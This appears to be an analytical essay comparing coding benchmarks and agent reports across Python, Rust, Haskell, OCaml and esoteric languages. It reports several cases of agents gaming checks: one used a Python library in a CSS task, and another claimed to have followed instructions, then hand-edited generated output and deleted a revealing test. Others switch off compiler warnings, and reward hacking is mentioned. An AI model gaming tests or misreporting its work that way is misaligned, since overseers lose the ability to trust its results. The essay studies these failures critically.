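A simpler method is to check only what a program prints for a given input. The model writes a complete program that reads some text and prints an answer. In this example, the tester supplies `5 2` and expects `10`, whatever the language. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues judged programs this way in *Agnostics*. But the model has to know how to read input in each language, and a model that doesn't can fail every problem in that language.

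Ivanova and colleagues used this method to extend LiveCodeBench, a Python benchmark, to 12 languages. LiveCodeBench collects problems from three programming-contest sites and records when each problem appeared. Two of the sites already use text input and output, but the third, LeetCode, requires a function, so the researchers wrote software to convert its tests to plain text. They read about 500 problems and found none that depended on features of a particular language. Their Python scores were within about 3 percentage points of the published ones on average, so the conversion doesn't seem to have made the problems much harder.

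The main results cover only problems from February to May 2025 (131 of them, inferred from the percentages). This helps to limit contamination, because most of the models with a known training cutoff have one in 2024 or earlier. The exceptions are OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, for which Ivanova and colleagues list a cutoff of August 2025. OpenAI released them that month, so the true cutoff was probably earlier, but contamination is harder to rule out for these models than for the others.

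### Results in twelve languages

Ivanova and colleagues report 24 sets of scores for 22 open models, because two GPT-OSS models appear at both low and medium reasoning effort. Each model wrote ten answers to every problem in every language, without running them, and its score is the average pass@1. These six are enough to show the range:

| Model | Python | Java | JavaScript | TypeScript | Rust | Scala |
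|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0% | 73.9% | 67.0% | 62.5% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium effort) | 71.1% | 70.4% | 70.5% | 70.3% | 70.5% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3% | 67.8% | 64.6% | 58.9% | 63.1% | 62.3% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4% | 40.8% | 10.8% | 10.5% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (medium effort) | 63.6% | 62.7% | 61.9% | 61.8% | 61.9% | 43.1% |
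| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 27.5% | 30.5% | 6.3% | 28.8% | 24.7% | 24.5% |

Models with similar Python scores can score very differently in Rust. In the most striking case, Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B score less than a point apart in Python, which is well within the variation between runs. In Rust, GPT-OSS-20B scores 61.9% and Nemotron scores 2.8%.

Nemotron's result also shows that a model can solve a problem in Python and fail to solve the same problem in another language. Even if Nemotron could solve in Python every problem it solved in Rust, only about one in 23 of its Python successes would have carried over. More attempts don't help much. Nemotron solved 18.3% of the Rust problems at least once in ten tries, compared with 80.9% for GPT-OSS-20B. Ivanova and colleagues note that Nemotron had no explicit training in multiple languages.

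GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, scores between 66% and 72% in ten of the 12 languages. The exceptions are C# and Scala, perhaps more because of the test than the model. At low effort it scores 56.0% in both Python and Rust. This is good evidence against the idea that language models are always much worse in languages with less public code. Wu and colleagues note that The Stack v2 has only about 12 GB of Rust after duplicates are removed, a small fraction of its Python but nearly three times its Haskell.

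Most of the models fall in between. Average scores are about 48% in Python, 44% in Java and C++, 33% in Rust and less than 29% in Scala.

Qwen3-235B-Thinking has the best Python score, but it solves problems less reliably in Rust. On a single try, it solves 74.0% of the problems in Python and 47.7% in Rust, a gap of 26 points. Given ten tries, it solves 87.0% at least once in Python and 82.4% in Rust, a gap of less than 5 points. Some narrowing is normal when both scores approach a ceiling. Still, Qwen can evidently write a working Rust program for most of these problems, but on many of them it does so only some of the time. That is very close to Gonzalez's complaint that she can't take success for granted.

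### How well Python rankings hold up

Even with gaps this large, the best models in Python could still be the best in Rust. A standard way to check is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For $n$ entries, where $d_i$ is the difference between an entry's rank in Python and its rank in Rust,

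$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Python rankings predict Rust rankings moderately well, but with some very large errors. For the 24 entries in Ivanova and colleagues' table, the squared differences between the two rankings add up to 871.5, which gives a rank correlation of $1 - 5229/13800$, or about 0.62.

Two Nvidia models, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B and the similar OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron, account for about 61% of that sum. Without them, the correlation rises to 0.85. Between Python and Java, the correlation is 0.89 even with them included. So Python rankings usually predict rankings in other languages well, but they can be far off for a model with unusual training.

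These correlations probably make Python scores look more useful than they are. The models' Python scores range from 17% to 74%, and a very weak model can be expected to do badly in every language. People usually choose between strong models, and among the six entries that score above 60% in Python, the correlation between Python and Rust scores is only 0.09. Six entries are too few for a precise estimate, but choosing by Python score can lead to a much weaker model for Rust. Qwen3-235B-Thinking ranks first in Python but sixth in Rust, 23 points behind GPT-OSS-120B.

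The entries are also not independent, because half are Qwen models, which share much of their design and probably much of their training data. A different selection of models could give a noticeably different correlation.

### Failures caused by the test

Some scores are hard to explain as differences in programming ability. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scores 28.8% in TypeScript but 6.3% in JavaScript. The two languages are so similar that solving a problem in TypeScript should require nearly all the knowledge needed to solve it in JavaScript. The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scores 22.6% in JavaScript, which makes a general weakness in JavaScript an even less likely explanation for the 32B model's low score.

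The way the programs read their input is a more plausible cause. Ivanova and colleagues ran JavaScript programs with Node.js and TypeScript programs with Deno, two tools that have different commands for reading text. If Qwen2.5-Coder-32B usually used a command that didn't work with their Node.js setup, it would fail most JavaScript problems even if its algorithms were good. That is a guess, but Ivanova and colleagues warn that input and output format problems may account for some failures.

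GPT-OSS-120B's low scores in C# and Scala could have a similar cause. An appendix to *Multi-LCB* lists Scala 2.11.8, from 2016, and Mono, an old C# system. A model that writes modern C# or Scala would lose marks for using features that these older tools don't support. However, the main text lists a much newer system for C#, so it isn't clear which one produced the C# scores.

Neither problem explains Nemotron's results. Its scores are low in seven or eight languages with quite different tools, and Rust programs by many other models ran without trouble.

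Ivanova and colleagues also sorted the failures by type. Wrong answers were the largest group in almost every language, including Python, and compile errors were much more common in C++, Java, Rust and Go than in Python. The researchers conclude that the main bottleneck is getting the algorithm right. But a program with the right algorithm also gives a wrong answer if it misreads a line of input or prints an extra space that the test doesn't allow. And wrong answers that are equally common in Python and Rust can't explain why a model does worse in Rust. The extra failures in Rust account for that gap, and compile errors seem to make up a substantial part of them.

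*Multi-LCB* leaves out Haskell, OCaml and every closed model, including those that most people use in coding agents. The models it tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are considerably stronger. It also uses only contest problems, which a single short program can solve.

### Why Elixir came first in AutoCodeBench

*AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the Tencent study that Valim cites in favour of Elixir, includes closed models. It contains 3,920 problems, about 196 for each of 20 languages. Claude Opus 4 solved 80.3% of the Elixir problems but only 40.3% of the Python ones.

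The two sets contain different problems, and the way Chou and colleagues made them probably favoured Elixir. They had a model, DeepSeek-V3, turn pieces of real code into complete solutions and write test inputs for them. They ran each solution to find the correct outputs, and the model then wrote a problem to match the solution. To remove easy problems, they discarded any that a weaker model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, solved in all ten attempts.

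This filter removed about a quarter of the Python problems. It probably worked less well in Elixir, because the weaker model was worse at the language and would have failed some easy problems. Chou and colleagues suggest this is why top models score so highly in low-resource languages. The researchers also had too little varied Elixir code to start from, so they created the Elixir problems by translating ones left over from the Python set.

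The share of problems that at least one model solved supports the same conclusion. It was 97.5% in Elixir but only 63.3% in Python. No model solved the other 36.7% of the Python problems, either because they were very hard or because the problems or their tests were faulty.

Chou and colleagues also made a smaller version, AutoCodeBench-Lite. They dropped problems with fewer than two correct answers across all the models, and then kept the hardest of the rest. Elixir's lead shrank dramatically:

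| Model | Python, full set | Elixir, full set | Python, Lite | Elixir, Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 40.3% | 80.3% | 56.9% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 40.8% | 80.8% | 61.5% | 63.9% |
| Grok-4 | 41.2% | 76.8% | 60.9% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.3% | 68.7% | 56.9% | 62.3% |

On the Lite version, Claude Opus 4's score in Elixir fell from first among the 20 languages to ninth. But problems were chosen for that version by how many models had solved them, which tends to even out scores between languages whatever the reason for the original difference. If models really were better at Elixir, this would hide some of their advantage, so the drop can't show that easy problems explained the whole lead. The stronger reason to doubt that models are better at Elixir is that nobody gave them the same problems in Elixir and Python.

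AutoCodeBench is more useful for comparing models within a language, since they all faced the same problems there. Claude Sonnet 4 and the small open model Qwen3-14B have almost identical Python scores, 37.2% and 37.8%. But Claude leads by 36.2% to 24.6% in Rust, and by 53.5% to 29.0% in Dart, a language mostly used for phone apps. As with Nemotron and GPT-OSS-20B, the Python scores don't predict these gaps. The unsolved Python problems may be part of the reason, since strong and weak models have less room to differ when many of the problems are too hard for all of them.

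### Agents that can run their programs

All these scores come from tests that gave the model one attempt at each problem. When Chou and colleagues showed DeepSeek-V3 the error messages from its programs and gave it three chances to fix the code, its average score across the 20 languages rose from 48.1% to 59.7%.

Some benchmarks test agents on work that is closer to an ordinary programming job. In SWE-bench Multilingual and Multi-SWE-bench, an agent receives the code of a real project and a description of a problem with it, and has to make the repair. These benchmarks can show which agent is better at repairing Rust projects. They are much less useful for comparing Rust with Java, because the projects and faults are different. They also leave out the less common languages, as Acher and Jézéquel (2026) point out in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*

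Wu and colleagues' experiment with agents allows a fairer comparison because it used the same 100 LiveCodeBench problems in all four languages. Each attempt had a limit of 40 turns and ten minutes. The table shows the share of problems for which an agent wrote a fully working program at some point.

| Model | Python | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
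| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 84% | 79% | 84% | 77% |
| Gemma 4 | 84% | 82% | 86% | 62% |

For the three strongest models, the language made almost no difference to whether the agent succeeded. GPT-5.5 solved all 100 problems in Python and 97 of them in OCaml, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better in OCaml than in Python.

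GPT-5.5's first programs differed more between the languages than its final ones did. They failed at least one test on 10 of the 100 problems in Python and on at least 27 in OCaml. A test that allowed only one attempt would have shown a clear gap between the languages, but the agent corrected nearly all its OCaml mistakes once it saw the errors.

The corrections take extra tokens. GPT-5.5 used about 1.30 times as many output tokens in OCaml as in Python for the same problem, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 1.28 times as many. GPT-5.5 used as many tokens in Java as in OCaml, and slightly more in Rust.

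Agents also used Python while solving OCaml problems. GPT-5.5 did so on 27% of them, sometimes for a quick calculation and sometimes to try out a full solution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent 23 turns exploring one difficult problem in Python, then wrote an OCaml program that passed all 42 tests on its first run. This is a very direct example of transfer, because the agent worked out the method in one language and then used it in another. It also shows that success in OCaml can depend on having Python available.

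After allowing for the language, Wu and colleagues found that the problem itself accounted for 94% of the variation in token use for GPT-5.5 and 97% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A problem that takes many tokens to solve in Python therefore usually takes many in OCaml too. At least for contest problems, this fits Gonzalez's first premise, that the hard part of programming is much the same in every language.

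These results are limited in two ways. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 solved every problem in Python, so the test was too easy to show how hard problems could get before the models' scores began to differ between languages. The problems also date from May 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5.5 came out in 2026, so its training data may include solutions to some of them. The *PerfArena* results show a similar pattern, but only for mainstream languages.

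### One program in many languages

A contest problem takes a few dozen lines of code. In *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, Yusuke Endoh (2026) gave Anthropic's agent a slightly larger task, which was to build a simplified version of Git, the version-control program, in 13 languages. Endoh helps develop Ruby and warns readers of a possible bias towards it.

The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, received a written specification and a set of tests. It first built four basic commands and then added four more. Endoh repeated this 20 times for each language, and also tested Python and Ruby with the added requirement that the agent satisfy a type checker. Counting the two stages separately, only three of the 600 runs failed, two in Rust and one in Haskell.

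On this task, success in Python predicts success in every other language on Endoh's list. His repeated runs also provide some evidence about reliability, which Wu and colleagues' single attempts cannot. They don't establish very high reliability, because an agent that passes 40 times out of 40 could still plausibly have a true failure rate as high as 7%. The program was also small, at roughly 200 to 500 lines, and Git is one of the most familiar programs an agent could be asked to imitate.

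The languages differed much more in cost. The whole program cost an average of $0.36 in Ruby, $0.38 in Python, $0.39 in JavaScript, $0.58 in OCaml and $0.74 in C. Shorter programs weren't always cheaper. The OCaml version was about the same length as the Ruby one, but took the agent 75% longer.

Scarce training data is an obvious explanation, and Endoh thinks it played a part. But three of his comparisons suggest that type checking also matters, because each adds types to a language that the agent knows well:

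| Language | Cost without type checking | Cost with type checking |
|---|---|---|
| Python | $0.38 | $0.57 (with mypy) |
| JavaScript | $0.39 | $0.62 (as TypeScript) |
| Ruby | $0.36 | $0.84 (with Steep) |

Python with a type checker cost almost exactly as much as OCaml, so some of OCaml's extra cost may come from its strict types rather than from the agent's lack of practice. But types can't explain all the differences, because Lua cost the same as OCaml without a type checker, and Java cost only $0.50 with one. The Ruby result may also reflect an unfamiliar tool as well as types, because Steep is less widely used than mypy.

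In the comments, a reader asked about Elixir, and another replied that it should be the best choice according to AutoCodeBench. Endoh tried it twice, and the runs cost $0.71 and $1.20, compared with $0.38 for each of two new runs in Ruby. Two runs are too few for a firm conclusion, but they show no sign of the large advantage that the AutoCodeBench scores seem to indicate. Another reader suggested that Elixir is bad at imitating the fixed-size numbers of lower-level languages. Endoh's specification includes its own hash function, and hash functions usually rely on such numbers, so a test can favor some languages even when the agent writes the same program in each.

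Acher and Jézéquel set a much harder task, building chess programs in 17 languages, from Python and Rust to COBOL, SQL and the proof language Lean. Acher gave it to Claude Code and Codex between February and April 2026. He told the agents what he wanted and reported errors, but didn't suggest algorithms. They produced at least one working program in every language. For several languages, including Lean and an old academic language called Icon, the researchers found no earlier open-source chess program of similar scope. The agents can't simply have copied one, although they had certainly seen chess programs in other languages.

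The cost varied far more than in Endoh's test. A typical program in a mainstream language took a handful of prompts and $2 to $30, by the researchers' standardised estimate. One in a more difficult language took about 25 to 50 prompts and $60 to $480. So an agent that can finish a program cheaply in Python may need ten times the prompts and money in another language.

The strongest chess programs were all written in mainstream compiled languages such as C++ and Rust. This is limited evidence of how well the agents code in each language, because a language's speed also affects how well a chess program plays. The program chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations. In a slow language it examines fewer of them in the same time, so it plays worse even if its algorithm is identical.

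Acher and Jézéquel avoid ranking the languages by how well agents write them. They set no fixed budget, and a session normally continued until the program worked and had stopped improving. This is a good way to find out whether an agent can ever succeed in a language, but it can't measure how often the agent would succeed on its first attempt, and Gonzalez's claim depends on that rate.

They also had to watch for cheating. One agent was supposed to build a chess program in CSS, a language for styling web pages, but its early drafts used a ready-made Python library to handle the chess. A test that checks only input and output would have counted this as a success in CSS. Ignoring the code makes such tests fair across languages, but it also makes them easy to fool unless someone inspects the code or removes Python from the agent's workspace.

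## Why agents have had trouble with Haskell, and how far they still do

Most of these comparisons leave out Haskell. *Perish or Flourish?* (Lang, Lang and colleagues, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on 721 LeetCode problems in Haskell, OCaml and Scala, with Java for comparison. GPT-5, the newest of the three, solved 61% of the problems in Java and 42% in Haskell. This is some of the clearest support for Gonzalez's fourth premise, that agents do worse in Haskell, although the study did not run GPT-5 as an agent.

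### Compile errors and wrong answers

A program could fail this test by not compiling, giving a wrong answer, or running for too long. The last column below, calculated from the other columns, leaves out programs that did not compile.

| Language | Passed | Compile error | Wrong answer | Too slow | Passed, among those that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haskell | 42.34% | 24.28% | 32.63% | 0.76% | 55.9% |
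| OCaml | 52.16% | 13.73% | 33.38% | 0.72% | 60.5% |
| Scala | 58.36% | 9.27% | 32.37% | 0% | 64.3% |
| Java | 61.14% | 4.62% | 27.48% | 6.76% | 64.1% |

GPT-5's Haskell programs failed to compile about five times as often as its Java programs. Among the programs that did compile, about 56% passed in Haskell ($42.34/(100-24.28)$) and about 64% in Java. Counting only these programs narrows the gap in pass rates from 19 points to 8.

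These two rates don't show how much of the gap comes from Haskell's rules and how much from weaker algorithms, because they cover different sets of problems. The Java rate covers 95% of the problems and the Haskell rate only 76%. That 76% may well be the easier problems, since a hard problem usually needs a longer program with more places to make a type error. Without compile errors, GPT-5's Haskell score could have stayed at 42%, if none of the rejected programs contained a correct algorithm, or risen as high as 67%, slightly above its Java score, if all of them did.

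Comparing the three models with each other is more informative. The share of Haskell programs that failed to compile barely changed, from 25.5% for GPT-3.5 to 21.4% for GPT-4o and 24.3% for GPT-5. Among the programs that did compile, however, the pass rate rose from 19% to 35% and then to 56%. Because the compile rates were similar, the selection of easier problems should have affected all three models about equally. Whatever made the newer models better at solving problems evidently helped them in Haskell too, but their grasp of Haskell's rules barely improved.

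Only Haskell's compile error rate failed to improve, which is odd because OCaml's fell from 43% to 14% over the same three models. The test may be part of the cause. LeetCode has no starter code for Haskell or OCaml, so Lang and colleagues wrote software to convert the Python starter code and work out the types. If the converter sometimes produced a faulty or awkward Haskell type, even a much better model would have had trouble compiling its answer. This is a guess, but it would explain why the error rate didn't fall below a certain level.

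The Java scores may also overstate GPT-4o's skill. Its pass rate in Java fell from 52.0% on problems published before its training cutoff to 32.8% on later ones, while its Haskell rate stayed low and stable. If the newer problems were simply harder, the Haskell rate should have fallen too, so the model had probably seen Java solutions to many of the older ones. Assuming that its Haskell rate stayed near its average of 27%, the gap on new problems was only about 6 points, compared with 16.5 overall. Part of the overall gap may therefore come from memorised Java answers rather than from a failure to generalise from Java to Haskell.

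Lang and colleagues tested the models under unusually hard conditions. They switched off GPT-5's reasoning, limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, and allowed only one attempt, without a compiler. Without reasoning, a model can't work through the types before it writes the code, which is a bigger handicap in Haskell than in Java.

They did let the models try to repair their programs, but we can learn little about agents from the results. The simpler repair prompt contained the model's old code and a statement that it had failed the tests and was not good functional programming. The wording was the same whatever had gone wrong, and no compiler messages were included. With this prompt, the number of correct Haskell programs from GPT-5 rose from 287 to 301. With a second prompt, which contained written instructions selected using the findings of code-checking tools, the number reached 295. All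 ten of the Haskell instructions were about style, such as removing redundant brackets, while the OCaml instructions explained how to fix type errors and undefined names.

The starting figure of 287 is 39.8% of the 721 problems, but the main results list 42.34%. Lang and colleagues don't explain the difference. Using 39.8% would widen the gap with Java to 21 points.

### Imperative habits in functional code

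Python and Java programmers mostly write programs in an imperative style, as a series of commands that change variables. Lang and colleagues found signs of this style in 88% of GPT-5's Haskell programs, up from 53% for GPT-3.5. They conclude that models reuse patterns from the languages that dominate their training data, which would be a form of interference.

The Haskell figure is weak evidence for that. Lang and colleagues searched for patterns such as `let` and heavy use of `if`, but `let` in Haskell only names a value, and neither pattern changes a variable. Longer programs will contain more of both. Their measures for the other two languages were better. In OCaml, which allows imperative code, they looked for variables and data that do change, and found them in 80% of GPT-5's programs, compared with 42% of GPT-4o's. In Scala, the most common style checker warning was about the word `return`,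 which Java functions need and Scala programmers avoid.

The models seem able to write in the functional style, but they don't seem to do so by default. Only 45% of GPT-5's correct Haskell programs were free of warnings from the code-checking tools, rising to 63% after the repair prompt with written instructions. In OCaml the figure rose from 44% to 91%. Lang and colleagues suspect "reward hacking", meaning that the model has learned to pass tests at the expense of quality. However, they did not examine its training, and their original prompt asked only for a correct program that passed all the tests. These habits make code harder to maintain, but a program with a redundant bracket or an imperative loop still works, so they can't explain why GPT-5 scored lower in Haskell.

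### Homework in OCaml

Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026) set stricter standards in *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*. They gave nine models from 2024 and early 2025 the homework from a second-year OCaml course at McGill University. An automatic grader and two teaching assistants checked the programs. To earn the top grade, "mastery", a program had to pass every test and follow the assignment's restrictions, such as a ban on changing a variable's value.

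The best model, o3-mini, reached mastery on 73.6% of the work, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 71.3% and GPT-4o on 69.8%. Only 8.7% of o3-mini's programs failed to compile, about a third of the work it didn't master. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote programs that failed to compile 67.9% of the time, about four-fifths of the work it didn't master. As models improve, a larger share of their failures seems to come from the problems themselves rather than the rules of the language.

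The models also tried to repair programs written by real students, 50 with syntax errors, 50 with type errors and 50 with faulty logic. Given the compiler's message, o3-mini fully repaired 82% of the syntax errors and 80% of the type errors. It fully repaired only 72% of the programs with faulty logic, for which it had the assignment but no failed tests. The models had one attempt at each repair, while an agent would normally get several. Zhang and colleagues also cite a system for Haskell that gave the older GPT-4 help from the compiler, checked its repairs with generated tests, and repaired 88.5% of the programs.

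In the hardest assignments, students had to build parts of a small programming language, such as a type checker. The models reached mastery on basic exercises two to three times as often as on these. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may be matching patterns from their training rather than understanding the theory. But these assignments were also much longer than the others, and nobody tried them in Python. Zhang and colleagues say their results allow no strict comparison between languages. The course dates from 2022, so the models may also have seen some of its homework.

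### Agents that can run the compiler

In Endoh's test, where the agent could run its programs, only one of the 40 Haskell stages failed. Haskell differed more from Python in time and cost. The Haskell version took 174 seconds and cost $0.74, compared with 75 seconds and $0.38 for Python, though the finished programs were about the same length.

Strict types explain only part of this, because OCaml has them too. The agent wrote the first four commands slightly faster in Haskell than in OCaml. Adding the next four took 100 seconds in Haskell and 47 in OCaml, and Haskell needed nearly twice as many rounds of running tools and reading the results. Haskell's purity may be one reason. When a Haskell function starts to read a file or print a message, its type has to change, and so do the types of the functions that call it, so extending a finished program takes more work. Endoh did not analyse the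 code closely enough to confirm this.

Wu and colleagues found a similar difficulty in OCaml. Their Qwen agent typically reached its first working program in one turn in Python and six in OCaml, while GLM-5.2 typically needed one turn in Python and three in OCaml. GLM-5.2 still solved nearly every problem in both languages, so the extra turns only delayed it.

*aoc 2025 llm benchmark recap* (2026) reports a hobbyist's February 2026 experiment with more models. Ten models worked as agents on the same ten puzzle parts from Advent of Code, an annual programming contest, in 12 languages, including Haskell. Seven models solved every part in Haskell on the first try, the same number as in Java. All ten did so in Python, and four in OCaml. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no mistakes in any language. Each model had only one run per language, so small differences mean little, and an AI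 helped write up the results.

The stricter rerun in *aoc 2025 llm benchmark recap strict mode* (2026) shows how a test can make agents look worse at Haskell than they are. Four models got perfect scores in Haskell, compared with seven in Python. Three others gave correct Haskell answers but lost their perfect scores because an AI reviewer mistook old files in their folders for the new solution. The reviewers checked only Haskell.

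One result from the rerun suggests that syntax may not be the only obstacle. Three models gave the same wrong answer to one puzzle, each in one or more of Haskell, Java, Clojure and Racket, which points to a shared mistake in the algorithm. Yet all three solved the puzzle in Python. Working in an unfamiliar language may have left them less able to think about the problem. Or each model may have had a small chance of making the mistake in any language, and 12 languages gave it 12 chances. We can't tell which, because each model tried the puzzle only once in each language.

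### What Haskell programmers report

Results on contest puzzles and a small copy of Git are weak evidence of how well agents handle large Haskell programs. The main evidence for those is the experience of people who use agents at work. They can describe how the code goes wrong, but they rarely count the agents' failures or try the same job in Python, and those with strong opinions are more likely to post.

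In 2025 two programmers at the Haskell consultancy Well-Typed took part in a study of AI and productivity by the research group METR. Each did about 20 small tasks, Sam on Haskell's main compiler and Matt on its build tool, Cabal, with AI allowed on some and not on others. They mainly used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in an editor that passed Haskell type errors back to the model, which let it work much more independently because it could correct its own types and missing imports. Matt found that it wrote routine definitions well, but that its larger solutions were "often the wrong idea" even when the syntax was correct. He planned to keep using AI. Sam also found it useful, but worried that programmers would stop thinking about the design of their software.

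By the end of the year, reports on the Haskell community forum were more favourable. In the discussion *AI Haskell Generation*, one programmer had Claude Code writing Haskell "all day every day". Over about three weeks it had been converting 45,000 lines of configuration files into Haskell for roughly $50 a day, while a person regularly checked on it and improved its instructions. Another said that Claude had written nearly all of a project under heavy guidance, and thought its first attempts were weaker than in JavaScript or Python but that the results might be on a par judged by how well the finished code worked. A third was impressed by both Claude and GPT but called them "incredibly inconsistent", which is close to Gonzalez's complaint.

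The later *Haskell 💜 Vibes* discussion was more divided. One participant argued that the language's strictness makes an agent's Haskell much easier to verify than its JavaScript. The same person worried that "the codebase is soup" after a couple of years of changes that each look fine by themselves.

*Bootstrapping XML schema definitions with Claude Opus 4.6*, a particularly detailed complaint from spring 2026, describes an attempt to have Claude write a program that would read an XML schema (a description of what a valid document contains) and generate Haskell code to handle such documents. Claude set up the files and tests quickly, but its first version ignored the schema and printed a fixed block of Haskell. The programmer then asked it to use this rough version to generate a better one, and to produce the test cases with the better one. Claude kept using the rough version while claiming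 that it had done as asked. Later it edited a generated file by hand and deleted the test that would have revealed the edit. The program failed badly when the programmer tried it on a real schema from work.

The Haskell in this case compiled and passed the tests. An agent could have printed a fixed block of text just as easily in Python, so the failure does not seem to come from the language. One reply blamed a lack of supervision and planning, and said the same model works significantly better in Claude Code than in GitHub Copilot, the harness used here. The case does show that passing tests can be very misleading when the agent also controls the tests.

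The August 2026 blog post *LLMs Will Cheese Your Types* describes trouble that has more to do with Haskell. Its author had worked with agents in Haskell since the start of the year, using models including Claude Opus 4.8. Haskell programmers often design types that rule out mistakes, such as a list that can never be empty. Agents agree to such a plan and then use an ordinary list with a check for emptiness, because that takes fewer changes. They also switch off compiler warnings instead of fixing the cause.

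Agents also tend to reuse an existing kind of error when they should add a new one, which is harder to spot. Suppose a shop's program has a type for order errors with two cases, an unknown customer, which includes a name, and an out-of-stock item. An agent adding a postcode check should add a third case, but it may instead report an unknown customer named "invalid postcode". The compiler accepts this because the name and the message are both text, and another part of the program may then look for a customer who doesn't exist.

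The blog post's explanation amounts to interference in design. Changing a widely used type is risky in Python because the code it breaks may not fail until the program runs, so it makes sense to avoid such changes. In Haskell, the compiler lists nearly every place that needs attention, so the same caution prevents a safe and useful change. If this is right, agents are applying a general lesson from Python where it no longer holds. The author has not tested the idea, and still hopes that Haskell's types will come to guide agents as the proof language Lean does in mathematics.

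Agents also make poor design choices outside Haskell. *AI Can Find the Code. It Didn't Know How the System Worked* (2026) describes a small test on Jenkins, a Java program of about two million lines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 12 of 21 bugs from their descriptions alone, and 13 when it was also told which files to change. The newer Opus 4.7 fixed 13 from the descriptions alone. The failed repairs that the author examined were reasonable Java code in the wrong place. For example, Sonnet tried to stop people from deleting a running job by adding a check to one command, but left every other way of deleting it open. Matt saw much the same thing in Cabal, although Java has far more public code than Haskell.

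### Haskell in autumn 2026

Reports from September 2026 suggest that short Haskell exercises are no longer much of an obstacle. *Teaching Haskell in the Age of LLMs, Part 1* (Zavialov, 2026) explains why the software company Serokell is redesigning its functional programming course. A student used to spend a week on a handful of small exercises, such as defining the factorial function without ordinary recursion. Now, Zavialov writes, each is "one prompt away from a complete, idiomatic solution". This differs sharply from the grades the early 2025 models got at McGill, although the exercises are different and Zavialov gives no success rates. He also finds that models still tend to produce quick fixes rather than principled ones.

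In *AI agents aha moment*, Pop (2026) describes a small repair to a Haskell project whose build had failed on a warning treated as an error. A Copilot agent worked out a fix from the error message, although it had no network access and so couldn't build the project to test it. The build then stopped at a second broken file, and the agent fixed that too when Pop asked. The agent evidently knew enough Haskell to act on a compiler message, but it needed two rounds because it could see only one error at a time.

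Slow feedback hinders agents in larger projects. *Tricorder MCP server* (Bakke, 2026) presents a tool from the consultancy Tweag that keeps Haskell's interactive compiler running in the background, so an agent can see new type errors without waiting for a full build. Faster checks should reduce the time lost to each compile error and might make agents less likely to avoid changing a type that many files use, but they won't help an agent that has chosen the wrong design.

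On short, self-contained problems, breaking Haskell's rules was probably the largest reason that models did worse in Haskell than in Java. Letting them use a compiler now removes most of that disadvantage, but takes extra time and tokens. It is harder to say how much of the disadvantage came from not knowing facts about Haskell, because a wrong library name and a type mistake both count as compile errors, and these tests hardly used outside libraries. There is less evidence that models are especially weak at algorithms in Haskell. Complaints about large programs are mostly about design, and nobody has measured whether agents design worse in Haskell than in Python. Gonzalez's copy of Symphony, which compiled before it stalled, probably belongs with these design problems.

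## Whether agents can work in languages they have hardly seen

Agents have trained on gigabytes of Haskell. To test them on languages with very little training data, researchers use esoteric languages, which people invent as puzzles or jokes and rarely use for real work. If Gonzalez is right, agents should be even less reliable in these languages than in Haskell. In March 2026, the best models could solve only a handful of simple problems in languages such as Brainfuck, which seemed to support her strongly. But in a follow-up study in June, GPT-5.4 solved 319 of 320 problems in four of these languages, working as an agent that could write and run its own tools.

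### How a Brainfuck program works

Urban Müller created Brainfuck in 1993 as a challenge to build the smallest possible compiler. Its memory is a long row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255 that starts at zero. A pointer marks the cell in use. The language has eight commands. `>` and `<` move the pointer right and left, `+` and `-` raise and lower the current cell by one, `,` reads a character, and `.` prints one. The commands between `[` and `]` repeat until the current cell is zero.

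This program adds 2 and 3 and prints the answer:

```
++>+++[<+>-]
++++++[<++++++++>-]<.
```

The first line puts 2 in one cell and 3 in the next. Its loop then takes 1 from the second cell and adds 1 to the first until the second holds 0 and the first holds 5. The second line adds 48 to the 5, in six steps of eight, before printing, because `.` prints a character by its code and the code for "5" is 53.

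This works only if the answer has one digit. For 5 and 7, the same method would give 60, which is the code for `<`. To print 12, a program has to work out the two digits and print them separately. To read 12, it has to build the number from a "1" and a "2". Numbers above 255 don't fit in one cell. Python does all of this automatically. A Brainfuck programmer also can't name cells, so they have to remember what each one contains and count the arrows needed to reach it.

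### The first results

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, wrote 80 short problems and gave them to five models in Brainfuck and four other esoteric languages:

- Befunge-98 arranges a program on a grid, and the computer can read it left, right, up or down.
- Whitespace ignores every character except spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda has no variables and builds everything out of functions.
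- Shakespeare programs look like plays. Each character stores a number, a pleasant noun is worth 1 and every adjective doubles it, so "a big big cat" is 4.

The problems range from easy ones, such as adding two whole numbers, to hard ones that need a standard algorithm, such as counting how many pairs in a list are out of order. Each prompt described the language. A program had to pass all six tests to count as a solution.

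The best models solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, GPT-5.4 had the highest score, solving nine of the 80 problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98 with up to five rounds of corrections. In Brainfuck it solved two problems on the first try and five with corrections. No model solved a problem outside the easiest quarter in any esoteric language.

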